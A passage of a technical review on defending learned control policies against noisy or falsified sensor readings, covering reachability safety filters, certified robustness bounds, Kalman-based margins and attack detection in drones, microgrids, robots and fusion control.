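Looking one step ahead is enough for the upper tank, because switching off the pump stops the level rising. It isn't enough for the lower tank, which keeps receiving water from the upper one after the pump stops. Reachability analysis handles such delayed effects. The designer computes a function $V$ in advance by working backwards from the unsafe states:

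$$V(x) = \min\Big(c(x),\; \max_u\,\min_d\, V(f(x,u,d))\Big)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the current safety margin, such as the distance below the overflow level, and $f$ gives the next state for action $u$ and disturbance $d$. If $V(x)$ is at least zero, some control strategy keeps the plant safe from then on under any disturbances within the assumed limits.

### Worst-case values from the policy's own network

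A designer without a plant model can use a learned policy's own predictions of future reward. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for policies that choose from a short list of actions. Their method passes the whole range of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer. Each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When a unit's input could have either sign, two straight lines bound its output. This gives a lower bound on the predicted reward of each action $a$:

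$$Q_L(a) = w_a^\top y + b_a - \sum_i \varepsilon_i|w_{a,i}|$$

where $y$ is the reading, and the weights $w_a$ and constant $b_a$ come from the bounding lines. Each input can have its own budget $\varepsilon_i$, which is useful when some inputs are angles and others are speeds.

Suppose the first two terms give 0.8 for accelerating and 0.6 for braking, but the absolute weights add up to 4 for accelerating and 0.5 for braking. With a budget of 0.1 on every input, the lower bounds are 0.4 and 0.55, so the policy brakes.

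In a simulation of a robot avoiding another moving agent, this rule reduced collisions under both noise and attack. Choosing among 11 headings took about 20 milliseconds. But when the researchers set the budget above roughly 0.1, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. They suggest that the larger range included states far from the training data, where the network predicted rewards badly. The bound applies to the network's prediction, so it protects the robot only if that prediction is accurate.

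### How GUARDIAN checks an action

*GUARDIAN* tests actions against a model of the plant instead of learned rewards. It protects systems in which a neural network estimates the state from readings such as camera images. At each control step, it does the following:

1. It forms a box around the received reading. If no component is off by more than ε, the true reading is in that box.
2. A verification program computes lower and upper bounds on the estimator's output for all readings in the box.
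3. The filter widens these bounds by $e$, the largest error that the estimator makes on genuine readings. The result is a set $\mathcal{X}$ that contains the true state.
4. It tests the controller's chosen action $u$ by finding the worst outcome over all those states and all allowed disturbances:

$$\Phi(\mathcal{X}, u) = \min_{s\in\mathcal{X}}\,\min_{d}\, V(f(s,u,d))$$

5. If $\Phi$ is at least zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action with the largest $\Phi$.

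The second step might place an aircraft taxiing on a runway between 7.0 and 8.5 metres left of the centreline. If the estimator can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, that range widens to between 6.5 and 9.0 metres. With the runway edge at 10 metres, the filter would let the aircraft steer gently left only if it could still recover from 9.0 metres.

The proof places no conditions on the controller that proposes the action. The experiments used simple conventional controllers, but a neural policy could replace them without any analysis of its weights. The set depends only on the latest reading or, in one experiment, the latest three. False readings therefore cannot build up an error over time, as they can in a Kalman filter, but unlike Sun and Zheng's method, this one doesn't use older readings to rule out states.

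### When no action suits every possible state

If the aircraft could be near either edge of the runway, no steering command is safe for both positions. *GUARDIAN* rules this out with two assumptions. First, near the boundary of the safe region, changing the control in one direction must improve or maintain safety for all the states in question. Second, the budget and the estimator's error must be small enough for the doubtful states to lie in one such area. The designer can check the first condition in advance, but the second depends on the reading and must be checked during operation.

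In the paper's one-dimensional example, the safe range is −1 to 1, and one step can move the state by at most 0.0101. The guarantee holds as long as the set of possible states does not extend both below −0.9899 and above 0.9899.

Under these assumptions, the plant stays safe even when no action passes the test in step 4. In the runway experiment, the set of possible states briefly extended outside the safe region. The filter steered fully to the right, which was the safe direction for every state in the set, and the aircraft stayed on the runway.

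The other assumptions are harder to verify. The designer measures the estimator's normal error after training, but a wet runway or unfamiliar markings could produce a larger error. An attacker on the network may exceed ε. In either case, the true state can lie outside the set, and the filter may approve a dangerous action.

### What the experiments added

In the runway experiment, the estimator processed simulated images of 8 by 16 pixels, and an attacker who knew the network could change each input by up to 0.021. The aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter. All 100,000 trajectories that the researchers sampled from the possible states also stayed on the runway. Each step took 0.032 seconds to compute, within the control interval of 0.1 seconds.

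The second experiment moved a simulated vehicle around a 10-metre square, using its distances to four landmarks. When the landmarks formed a triangle instead of a square, the same budget caused larger estimation errors in some places. The verification program detected this sensitivity, and the filter kept the vehicle further from the edge there. With each arrangement, all 20 sample trajectories stayed safe, but a reachability filter that treated the estimate as exact did not keep them all safe. The estimator was smaller than in the runway experiment, and a step took 0.0042 seconds.

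Finally, the researchers compared *GUARDIAN* with three filters based on control barrier functions. A control barrier function measures the safety margin, and the filter limits how fast that margin may shrink. Two of these filters were more cautious than *GUARDIAN*, and the third crossed the safety limit. When the researchers raised the budget from 0.1 to 0.2, all three performed worse, and one could no longer always find an allowed action.

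The largest obstacle is the number of state variables. Designers usually compute $V$ on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a system with three variables needs a million points, and one with six needs a trillion. This rules out the exact calculation for a walking robot or a power grid.

### Adding a margin around a Kalman estimate

A designer could build a similar set around a Kalman estimate. The set would have to allow for the filter's worst-case amplification of ε, which can exceed 1 on an unstable plant. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the guarantee would also have to allow a small probability of failure.

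*Estimation-Aware Reachability* gives a probabilistic safety guarantee that covers noise but not attacks. It includes the estimator's covariance in the reachability calculation. It also assumes that an adversary chooses each innovation, within κ times its normal standard deviation, and it enlarges the obstacle by κ times the largest standard deviation of the estimated position. For a two-dimensional position, κ = 3 gives at least a 98.9% probability of being safe at any given moment.

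The researchers tested the method on a simulated drone flying past an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. Each row below summarises 2,000 flights:

| Safety filter | Flights with a collision | Distance from obstacle's centre at first intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimate as exact | 70.8% | 0.78 m |
| Fixed margin for typical uncertainty, κ = 3 | 0.20% | 1.29 m |
| Fixed margin for the largest uncertainty, κ = 3 | 0% | 1.63 m |
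| Estimation-aware, κ = 2 | 1.55% | 1.22 m |
| Estimation-aware, κ = 3 | 0% | 1.41 m |

Ignoring the estimation error performed very badly, but a fixed margin did nearly as well as the new method. The new method had a clearer advantage when a simulated vehicle had to evade a pursuer, with collision rates of 0.1 to 2.5%, compared with 4.1 to 10.7% for fixed margins. However, the new method intervened in 91 to 100% of those encounters.

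The guarantee applies to each moment separately. If failures at different moments were independent, a 1.1% risk at each of 100 moments would give a 67% chance of at least one failure. The simulated drone failed far less often than this because the calculation is cautious in other ways.

A stealthy attack could break this guarantee, because the estimation error could outgrow the margin while the covariance stayed the same.

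*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) replaces the probability with a strict bound. Its method predicts how the estimate will evolve under a prescribed controller and computes an envelope around that path that is guaranteed to contain the true state. It also ensures that a safe action exists within the actuators' limits. This guarantee would also fail if an attack pushed the estimation error past the bound used for the envelope.

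### Showing a drone policy the worst case

A filter can give the policy a pessimistic reading instead of overriding its actions. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, published in July 2026, compares the two approaches for delivery drones whose satellite navigation is unreliable. Each simulated episode had about 65 drones, and once a second the policy commanded each one to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counted as a near mid-air collision.

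The policy had trained only on accurate data, so any improvement came from the filter, not from training on attacks. For each pair of drones, the filter moved their reported positions towards each other and adjusted their speeds so that they appeared to approach as fast as the assumed error allowed. With an assumed position error of up to 42 metres in each direction, two drones 180 metres apart could appear only 96 metres apart.

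The table gives near mid-air collisions per 100 episodes with this setting:

| Largest actual position error | Unfiltered readings | Worst-case readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 |
| 15 m | 19 | 2 |
| 30 m | 31 | 1 |
| 45 m | 23 | 1 |
| 60 m | 67 | 8 |

Across all error levels, the average fell from 24 to 2. In the last two rows, the error exceeds the assumed 42 metres, and the protection in this test weakened only gradually. When the researchers assumed an error of only 6 metres, near mid-air collisions remained frequent at actual errors of 15 metres or more.

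With accurate navigation, the filter raised the count from 2 to 8. Chance could explain part of the rise because the numbers are small, but the researchers attribute it to needless caution. In dense traffic, a drone that slows for a false danger can get in another drone's way. The researchers also expect longer flights and lower traffic capacity, but they did not measure either.

The simulated attack made drones appear further apart than they were, and the filter moved their apparent positions closer together, so the test suited the filter well. An attacker who made distant drones appear close would probably cause more unnecessary braking. The filter also assumes the reported headings are correct. The researchers warn that a false heading could defeat the filter by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing.

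The other approach used the same worst-case positions but overrode the policy's actions with a barrier function. It produced no measurable improvement, although a barrier filter can provide a formal guarantee that the pessimistic readings cannot. The researchers blame its one-second horizon, which disrupted manoeuvres the policy had learned to spread over many steps. This objection applies less to *GUARDIAN*, whose function $V$ covers the whole future, but computing $V$ on a grid for 65 drones would be impossible.

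### Neural observers with a stability proof

The methods so far accept an estimator's error and plan around it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, instead train a neural observer whose error provably shrinks. They measure the error η by $V(\eta) = \eta^\top P\eta$, where $P$ is a fixed positive definite matrix, and aim to make $V$ fall at a guaranteed rate. This $V$ is unrelated to the safety function above.

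Training has two stages. The first penalises the network wherever $V$ fails to fall fast enough at sampled errors. The second adjusts the weights until they satisfy a matrix inequality that covers all errors, not only the sampled ones. For an observer with 576 neurons, two-stage training took 895 seconds, compared with 2,210 seconds when the researchers used the inequality from the start. The two-stage observer was also slightly more accurate.

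The proof requires known matrices for the linear part of the plant and a limit on how fast the remaining forces change. It covers disturbances to the plant but not measurement noise or an attacker, so it does not account for errors like the one in the earlier scalar filter with $a = 1$, where a constant false offset reached the estimate in full at any gain.

The neural observer multiplies the innovation by 100 before the network processes it, so the observer is probably also sensitive to sudden false readings. In a simulation without attacks, the observer reduced a drone's landing error from 2.20 to 0.15 metres by estimating the air cushion near the ground.

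Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the model doesn't match the plant, and the certificate did not prevent frequent failures. After they randomly changed two of an aircraft model's matrices by half their overall size, the aircraft stayed within its limits in 56 of 100 trials with the large neural observer and in 49 with a linear one, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How much sensor error a finished policy tolerates

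All these guarantees start from an assumed error size. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how much sensor error a given policy can tolerate before its expected reward falls below a chosen level. They mention the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which uses a certainty-equivalent policy, as a system that needs such validation.

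The method requires finitely many states, actions and possible readings, and a policy with finite memory. The model gives the probability of each reading in each state. A tolerance of $\Delta p$ means each of these probabilities may change by up to $\Delta p$. For example, if a rover mistakes angular sand for smooth sand 1% of the time, a tolerance of 0.1 allows that rate to rise to 11%.

For any value of $\Delta p$, the algorithm finds the changes that reduce the expected reward most. A larger $\Delta p$ never improves this worst case, so the algorithm can find the largest acceptable value by repeatedly halving the search interval. If 0.5 is too large and 0.25 is acceptable, it tries 0.375 next. Reaching a precision of one ten-millionth takes 24 halvings.

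The changed probabilities can stay fixed, as with a badly calibrated sensor, or depend on the history, as with an attacker who times the errors. In a small rover problem with a permitted loss of 10%, the tolerance was 0.108 for fixed changes and 0.101 for history-dependent ones. The history-dependent version is easier to compute. Computing it took about half an hour for a problem with 16,385 states, while the fixed version took almost three and a half hours for one with 6,273 states.

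The tolerance at which an agent loses 5% of its expected reward differs greatly between tasks. It is only 0.003 for an agent that listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, and 0.14 for a rover that samples rocks. If a filter's memory is finite, a designer could use such figures to compare a policy with and without the filter, though Kraske and colleagues did not make that comparison.

The method assumes that the finite model is correct and that no reading occurs that is impossible under the model. Another problem for security is that $\Delta p$ measures how often readings are wrong, not by how much. Suppose a sensor always reports a level of 8 cm correctly, and an attacker makes it always report 7 cm. The reading changes by only 1 cm, but the probability of the correct reading falls from 1 to 0, so $\Delta p$ is 1. A policy that tolerates frequent random errors may therefore still fail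 against a small, constant falsification.

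## Evidence from power grids, process plants and working robots

Outside the standard benchmarks, the main examples that combine an estimator, a learned policy and falsified readings are the ARMOR drone controller and several controllers for small power grids. Power-grid studies often include attacks on an estimator, but most use a conventional controller instead of a learned policy. Many working robots run a learned policy on filtered readings, but their designers mostly test them against noise, delay and collisions rather than falsified readings.

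### Telling an attack from a load change

A power grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and a frequency controller corrects this by changing the generators' output. In a microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own, a sudden change in demand or in solar and wind power can look like an attack. *Load frequency control based on reinforcement learning for microgrids* (2025) therefore uses an unknown-input observer, which simultaneously estimates the grid's state, the load change, and the falsification of both measurement and control signals. The controller combines the attack estimates with a policy trained with DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions.

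An observer of this kind can treat each unknown as an extra state variable. In a simplified grid with one frequency deviation $x$,

$$x_{k+1} = ax_k + bu_k + d, \qquad y_k = x_k + f$$

where $d$ is the load change, $f$ is the falsification and $b$ is the effect of the control action $u$. The falsification changes the reading $y$ at once but has no direct effect on the grid. The load change moves the real frequency gradually, at a rate that the model predicts. The observer uses this difference to attribute a deviation to one or the other.

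One sensor is not enough to separate a load change from an attack if both last. With $a = 0.9$ and no control action, a load change that lowers the frequency by 0.02 Hz per step eventually holds it 0.2 Hz below normal. If an attacker then adds 0.2 Hz to the reading, the reading matches that of a grid with no load change and no attack. In general, an observer cannot separate constant unknowns that outnumber the sensors. If every reading could be false, there would be one unknown for each sensor plus the load change, so the method needs some readings that the attacker cannot alter.

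The microgrid controller reportedly kept the frequency secure while both signals were under attack at the same time and the load and renewable generation were changing. A harder test would be a falsified signal made to resemble a load change.

Two related designs use different components. To reduce false alarms, *Prescribed-Time Mitigation of False Data Attacks in Microgrid Load Frequency Control* adds an alarm threshold that adapts to conditions. *A Multi-layer Resilient Control Framework for Networked Microgrids* uses a neural network as the observer and a second learned component to compensate for the attack.

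### Replacing a suspect reading

A simpler defence replaces a suspicious reading with an estimate. In *A Novel Model-Free Defense Scheme for Power Systems Stability Under Cyber Attacks*, Oshnoei, Peykarporsan and colleagues use an observer to estimate the grid frequency. If the reading differs from the estimate by 0.03 Hz or more, the controller receives the estimate instead.

The method uses reinforcement learning only to tune the observer beforehand, and a conventional proportional-integral controller adjusts the generators. The researchers call the method model-free because it needs no grid model in operation, but they used a detailed model to tune it.

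Tests of the method used a real-time simulator and a model of four generators and 12 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet). The attacks included false offsets of 0.5 to 0.8 Hz, ramps, a sine wave and random errors. The defence kept the frequency at 60 Hz during attacks that otherwise moved it far from that value.

These offsets were at least 16 times the alarm threshold, so they were easy to detect. A constant offset below 0.03 Hz would go undetected, but it would shift the real frequency by less than 0.03 Hz. A slow drift could do more harm, because the observer corrects its estimate to match the same reading. In the simplest linear version of the observer, with a bandwidth of 10 radians per second, a steady drift would trigger the alarm only if it exceeded about 0.8 Hz per second. Below that rate, the estimate would follow the false reading and offer no protection.

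A more accurate estimator would not remove this problem. Tasooji and Khodadadi (2025) compare an extended Kalman filter with a cubature filter, a close relative of the unscented filter, in *Cubature Kalman Filter as a Robust State Estimator Against Model Uncertainty*. They report that the cubature filter is more accurate and detects attacks more reliably on a simulated generator. Their proof does not establish that it is more accurate, because it compares upper bounds on the two errors, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

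### What false alarms and missed attacks cost

Any defence triggered by an alarm can also act when there is no attack. In *Performance and Resilience of Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation*, Lakshminarayana, Karachiwala and colleagues (2019) calculated how much false alarms and missed attacks degrade a control loop with a Kalman filter and a chi-squared detector. When the alarm sounds, the controller estimates the error the attacker has added to the reading and subtracts it. They assumed that the attacker knows the whole system and chooses the false readings that cause the largest total estimation error.

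A larger change to a sensor reading does more harm but is more likely to set off the alarm. In an example with one state, a sensor noise variance of 10 and a disturbance variance of 1, the most damaging change to a single reading was 10, about three times the standard deviation of the noise. The detector caught this change 30% of the time, but the attacker still gained more from the larger error than they lost to detection.

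The researchers measured how much false alarms and missed attacks each increased estimation error compared with a perfect detector. They simulated the loop without an attack to measure false alarms, and with the most damaging attack to measure missed attacks. Raising the threshold reduced the error from false alarms but increased the error from missed attacks. The best threshold depended on how accurately the controller could guess the falsification. When that guess was typically off by 5, false alarms added very little error even at a low threshold. When it was typically off by 15, responding at every step added more error than the attacks that a moderate threshold would miss.

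The filter's gain, 0.27 in this example, explains the difference. The estimate's normal error has a standard deviation of about 1.6. A wrong correction of 15 shifts the estimate by 4.1, two and a half times that, while a wrong correction of 5 shifts it by 1.4.

The controller could discard the suspect reading instead, but false alarms occur when the reading and the prediction disagree most, which is often when the reading is most useful to the filter. At a threshold of 10, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.16%, each false alarm would make the filter skip a correction of at least 3.2.

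The same paper shows that even a perfect response to alarms may not be enough. In a detailed simulation of a nine-bus grid, the controller was supposed to hold one bus at 192 kilovolts, and the attacker could change that bus's reading by up to 46 kilovolts. Whenever the alarm sounded, the controller removed the falsification completely. The real voltage still fell to about 150 kilovolts within 30 steps, while the estimated voltage stayed near the target.

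The attack achieved almost the full 46 kilovolts. In the filter's model, a voltage deviation persists, so the estimate eventually includes the whole offset, as in the earlier scalar example with $a = 1$. The innovations then return to normal, so the probability of detecting the attack fell over time, whereas a simple ramp became easier to detect.

The controller in this study was linear. A learned policy might respond worse to false alarms, because a wrong correction makes the estimate jump in a way that would rarely occur during training with an ordinary filter. Including false alarms in training would be a sensible precaution.

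### Small errors in the inputs of learned grid controllers

Learned grid controllers can be very sensitive to small errors. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, trained policies with two algorithms, PPO and A2C, to regulate voltage in simulated grids. They compared these with model predictive control, which uses a simplified grid model to calculate the best actions. The attacker could change the inputs by up to 5% on a normalised scale. It did not know the policy's weights, but it could submit inputs and observe the resulting actions. The table shows average rewards, where values closer to zero are better:

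| Grid and controller | No attack | Random errors | Errors chosen to distort the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses, model predictive control | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 buses, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 buses, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 buses, model predictive control | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 buses, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 buses, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

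The results varied widely between tests, which may explain why random errors seem to help PPO on the larger grid. But the chosen errors hurt both learned policies much more than they hurt model predictive control. In one case, the PPO policy charged a battery during peak demand and overloaded a power line for more than eight hours of a simulated day.

Chen and colleagues argue that such small changes would pass the grid's bad-data checks, but they did not test this with a detector. An attacker who only wants to distort the action has no reason to make the changes consistent with one another, so a residual check might catch them. Making them consistent would leave the attacker fewer options and probably weaken the attack.

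The experiment also cannot show whether a filter would help, because the researchers inserted the errors directly before the policy.

### Air hockey with and without a filter

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge of 2023 compared several designs on one task. Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024), in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, describe how teams controlled a simulated robot arm from noisy readings that sometimes lost track of the puck. Four teams explained their methods in detail:

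| Team | How it estimated the puck's state | Controller | Qualifying score | Tournament points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Extended Kalman filter with a learned puck model | Optimal control, with a network that recalls precomputed shots | 73.8 | 33 |
| Air-HocKIT | Kalman filter | Five learned policies | 66.2 | 20 |
| RL3_polimi | Simplified Kalman filter | Learned policies and tuned rules | 41.0 | 11 |
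| SpaceR | Memory of a learned world model | One learned policy | 34.4 | 21 |

The teams chose differently because they needed different things from the estimate. AiRLIHockey planned each shot from the probable path of the puck, so it needed the puck's speed and the uncertainty in both position and speed. Air-HocKIT had a problem with lost tracking, which froze the reported position and dropped the reported speed to zero. The team reproduced this fault and the noise in training, and gave its policies the filter's estimated position.

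SpaceR gave its policy the puck's position but not its speed, so the network had to infer speed from memory. SpaceR's world model already learned to predict the game, so a separate filter was probably less useful. RL3_polimi filtered the puck readings, but its rule-based controller ignored the robot's joint sensors and assumed that the arm had reached the last commanded position. Falsified joint readings would therefore barely affect that controller, but it would also barely respond to real readings showing that the arm had failed to move.

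Noise had little effect on most teams, while lost tracking and disturbances to the puck did much more harm. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect of noise to the filters, but they did not test the same agents without filters. The teams also differed in many other ways, so the scores do not measure how much filtering contributed. For example, a faulty policy hurt Air-HocKIT's result in the first round, but the team beat SpaceR 23 to 3 in the second.

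The top three teams also played on real robots, where they all performed considerably worse than in simulation. Reading the sensors, computing an action and executing it took about 40 milliseconds in total, or two control steps, and the teams had not trained their agents for this delay. The organisers had to add a safety layer and adjust the agents by hand.

### Filters that expect collisions

In ball games, a collision changes the ball's motion suddenly, in a way that a smooth model of motion cannot predict. Filters for these games therefore follow the readings more closely around a collision, whereas a grid defence gives a surprising reading less weight.

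In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) built a tabletop robot for a magnetic game similar to air hockey. Its policy trained on the exact state in simulation and received estimates from an extended Kalman filter on the real robot. The filter assumes small disturbances in the middle of the board and much larger ones near the walls and players, where the ball may bounce. In the scalar example with $a = 1$, raising the assumed disturbance variance from 0.01 to 1 would increase the gain from about 0.1 to 0.6, so a false reading near a wall could move the estimate much more than one in the middle of the board.

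The policy worked on the real robot without further training, so a filter added afterwards was adequate here. The robot still missed some shots by 0.5 to 1.5 cm, which the researchers attribute to the policy and to perception, not to hardware failures. The policy has to anticipate an offset of less than a centimetre between the intended and actual position of its player. The largest physical cause is the magnetic coupling, which lags by about 0.4 cm when the player changes direction. Damping in the drive and the filter's uncertainty about position add to the offset. An accurate motor model was essential, because policies trained with an idealised motor failed on the robot immediately, even when training included random variations in the simulator.

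*SMASH* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that plays table tennis. If the ball's reported position falls far enough behind its predicted position, the robot's filter treats this as a return by the opponent and restarts from the current reading. That is reasonable in table tennis, but a false reading that far behind the prediction would completely replace the estimate instead of triggering an alarm.

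A Kalman estimate can also be too poor for a policy to use alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) taught a small humanoid to dribble a football into a goal. The robot often loses sight of the ball, and its Kalman tracker may then give the wrong position. They added a recurrent network that predicts the ball's movement while it is out of sight and corrects the prediction only when a new observation arrives. After 30 minutes of practice on the real robot, the policy with this network scored in every test, while a policy without memory never scored, although both received the same Kalman estimates, including the time since the last sighting.

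This robot's reward also comes from its own estimates. The researchers note that an error in the estimated ball position can lead the robot to record a goal that never happened, so they counted real goals separately. Falsified readings during practice could therefore mislead the robot at the time and also teach it the wrong behaviour.

### Drone racing and nuclear fusion

A learned policy can perform extremely well when it acts on estimates. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that their racing drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift estimates its motion from a camera and inertial sensors, but small errors accumulate. To correct this drift, a neural network locates the corners of the racing gates, and a Kalman filter combines these detections with the gates' known positions. The team first trained the policy in simulation, then continued its training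 with errors modelled on the estimator's behaviour in real flights. This exposed it to the estimator's faults without thousands of risky flights.

Later teams have differed on whether to use a state estimator. In 2024 Ismail Geles and colleagues flew a drone through gates at up to 40 kilometres per hour with a policy that acted directly on camera images. Training in simulation used the drone's true state to judge the policy's actions, but the policy did not need a state estimate in flight. A team from Delft University of Technology used an explicit estimator that combined a single camera, inertial sensors and a model of the drone. Its drone reached about 100 kilometres per hour and beat three human champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The drones and tracks differed, so the speeds do not show which approach is better.

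In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues used a learned policy to control the TCV fusion device in Lausanne directly from sensor readings. Conventional control first reconstructs the hot plasma's position and shape from magnetic readings, then corrects both with several controllers. The new policy received 92 readings and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. This avoided designing separate controllers for each plasma shape, and the network was small enough to compute an action within 50 microseconds. The simulated training included sensor noise and delays. The policy controlled real plasmas, but it had no predicted readings that it could use to detect a false one.

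In 2023 Brendan Tracey and colleagues controlled the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurately in simulation and reduced a lasting error in its current, partly by giving the policy its accumulated past error. This helps correct a lasting error that the sensors can measure, but if the sensors themselves have a false offset, it would drive the plasma towards the wrong value.

### Attacks on physical plants

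The reported tests of these robots, drones and the fusion device did not include deliberately falsified readings. The two-tank policies from the first section were also tested on real equipment, but with ordinary noise and model errors.

Researchers have attacked the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore, a small working water plant with six stages and conventional control. Its operators recorded 11 days of operation, including four with attacks. One of the 36 attacks raised the reported level of a tank by 1 millimetre per second in an attempt to make the controller empty the tank. Slow drift like this passes most easily through a simple Kalman filter.

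Lakshminarayana and colleagues cite the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid as a reason to study falsified data. But the intruders cut the power by remotely opening circuit breakers, and filtering the sensor readings would not have stopped those commands.
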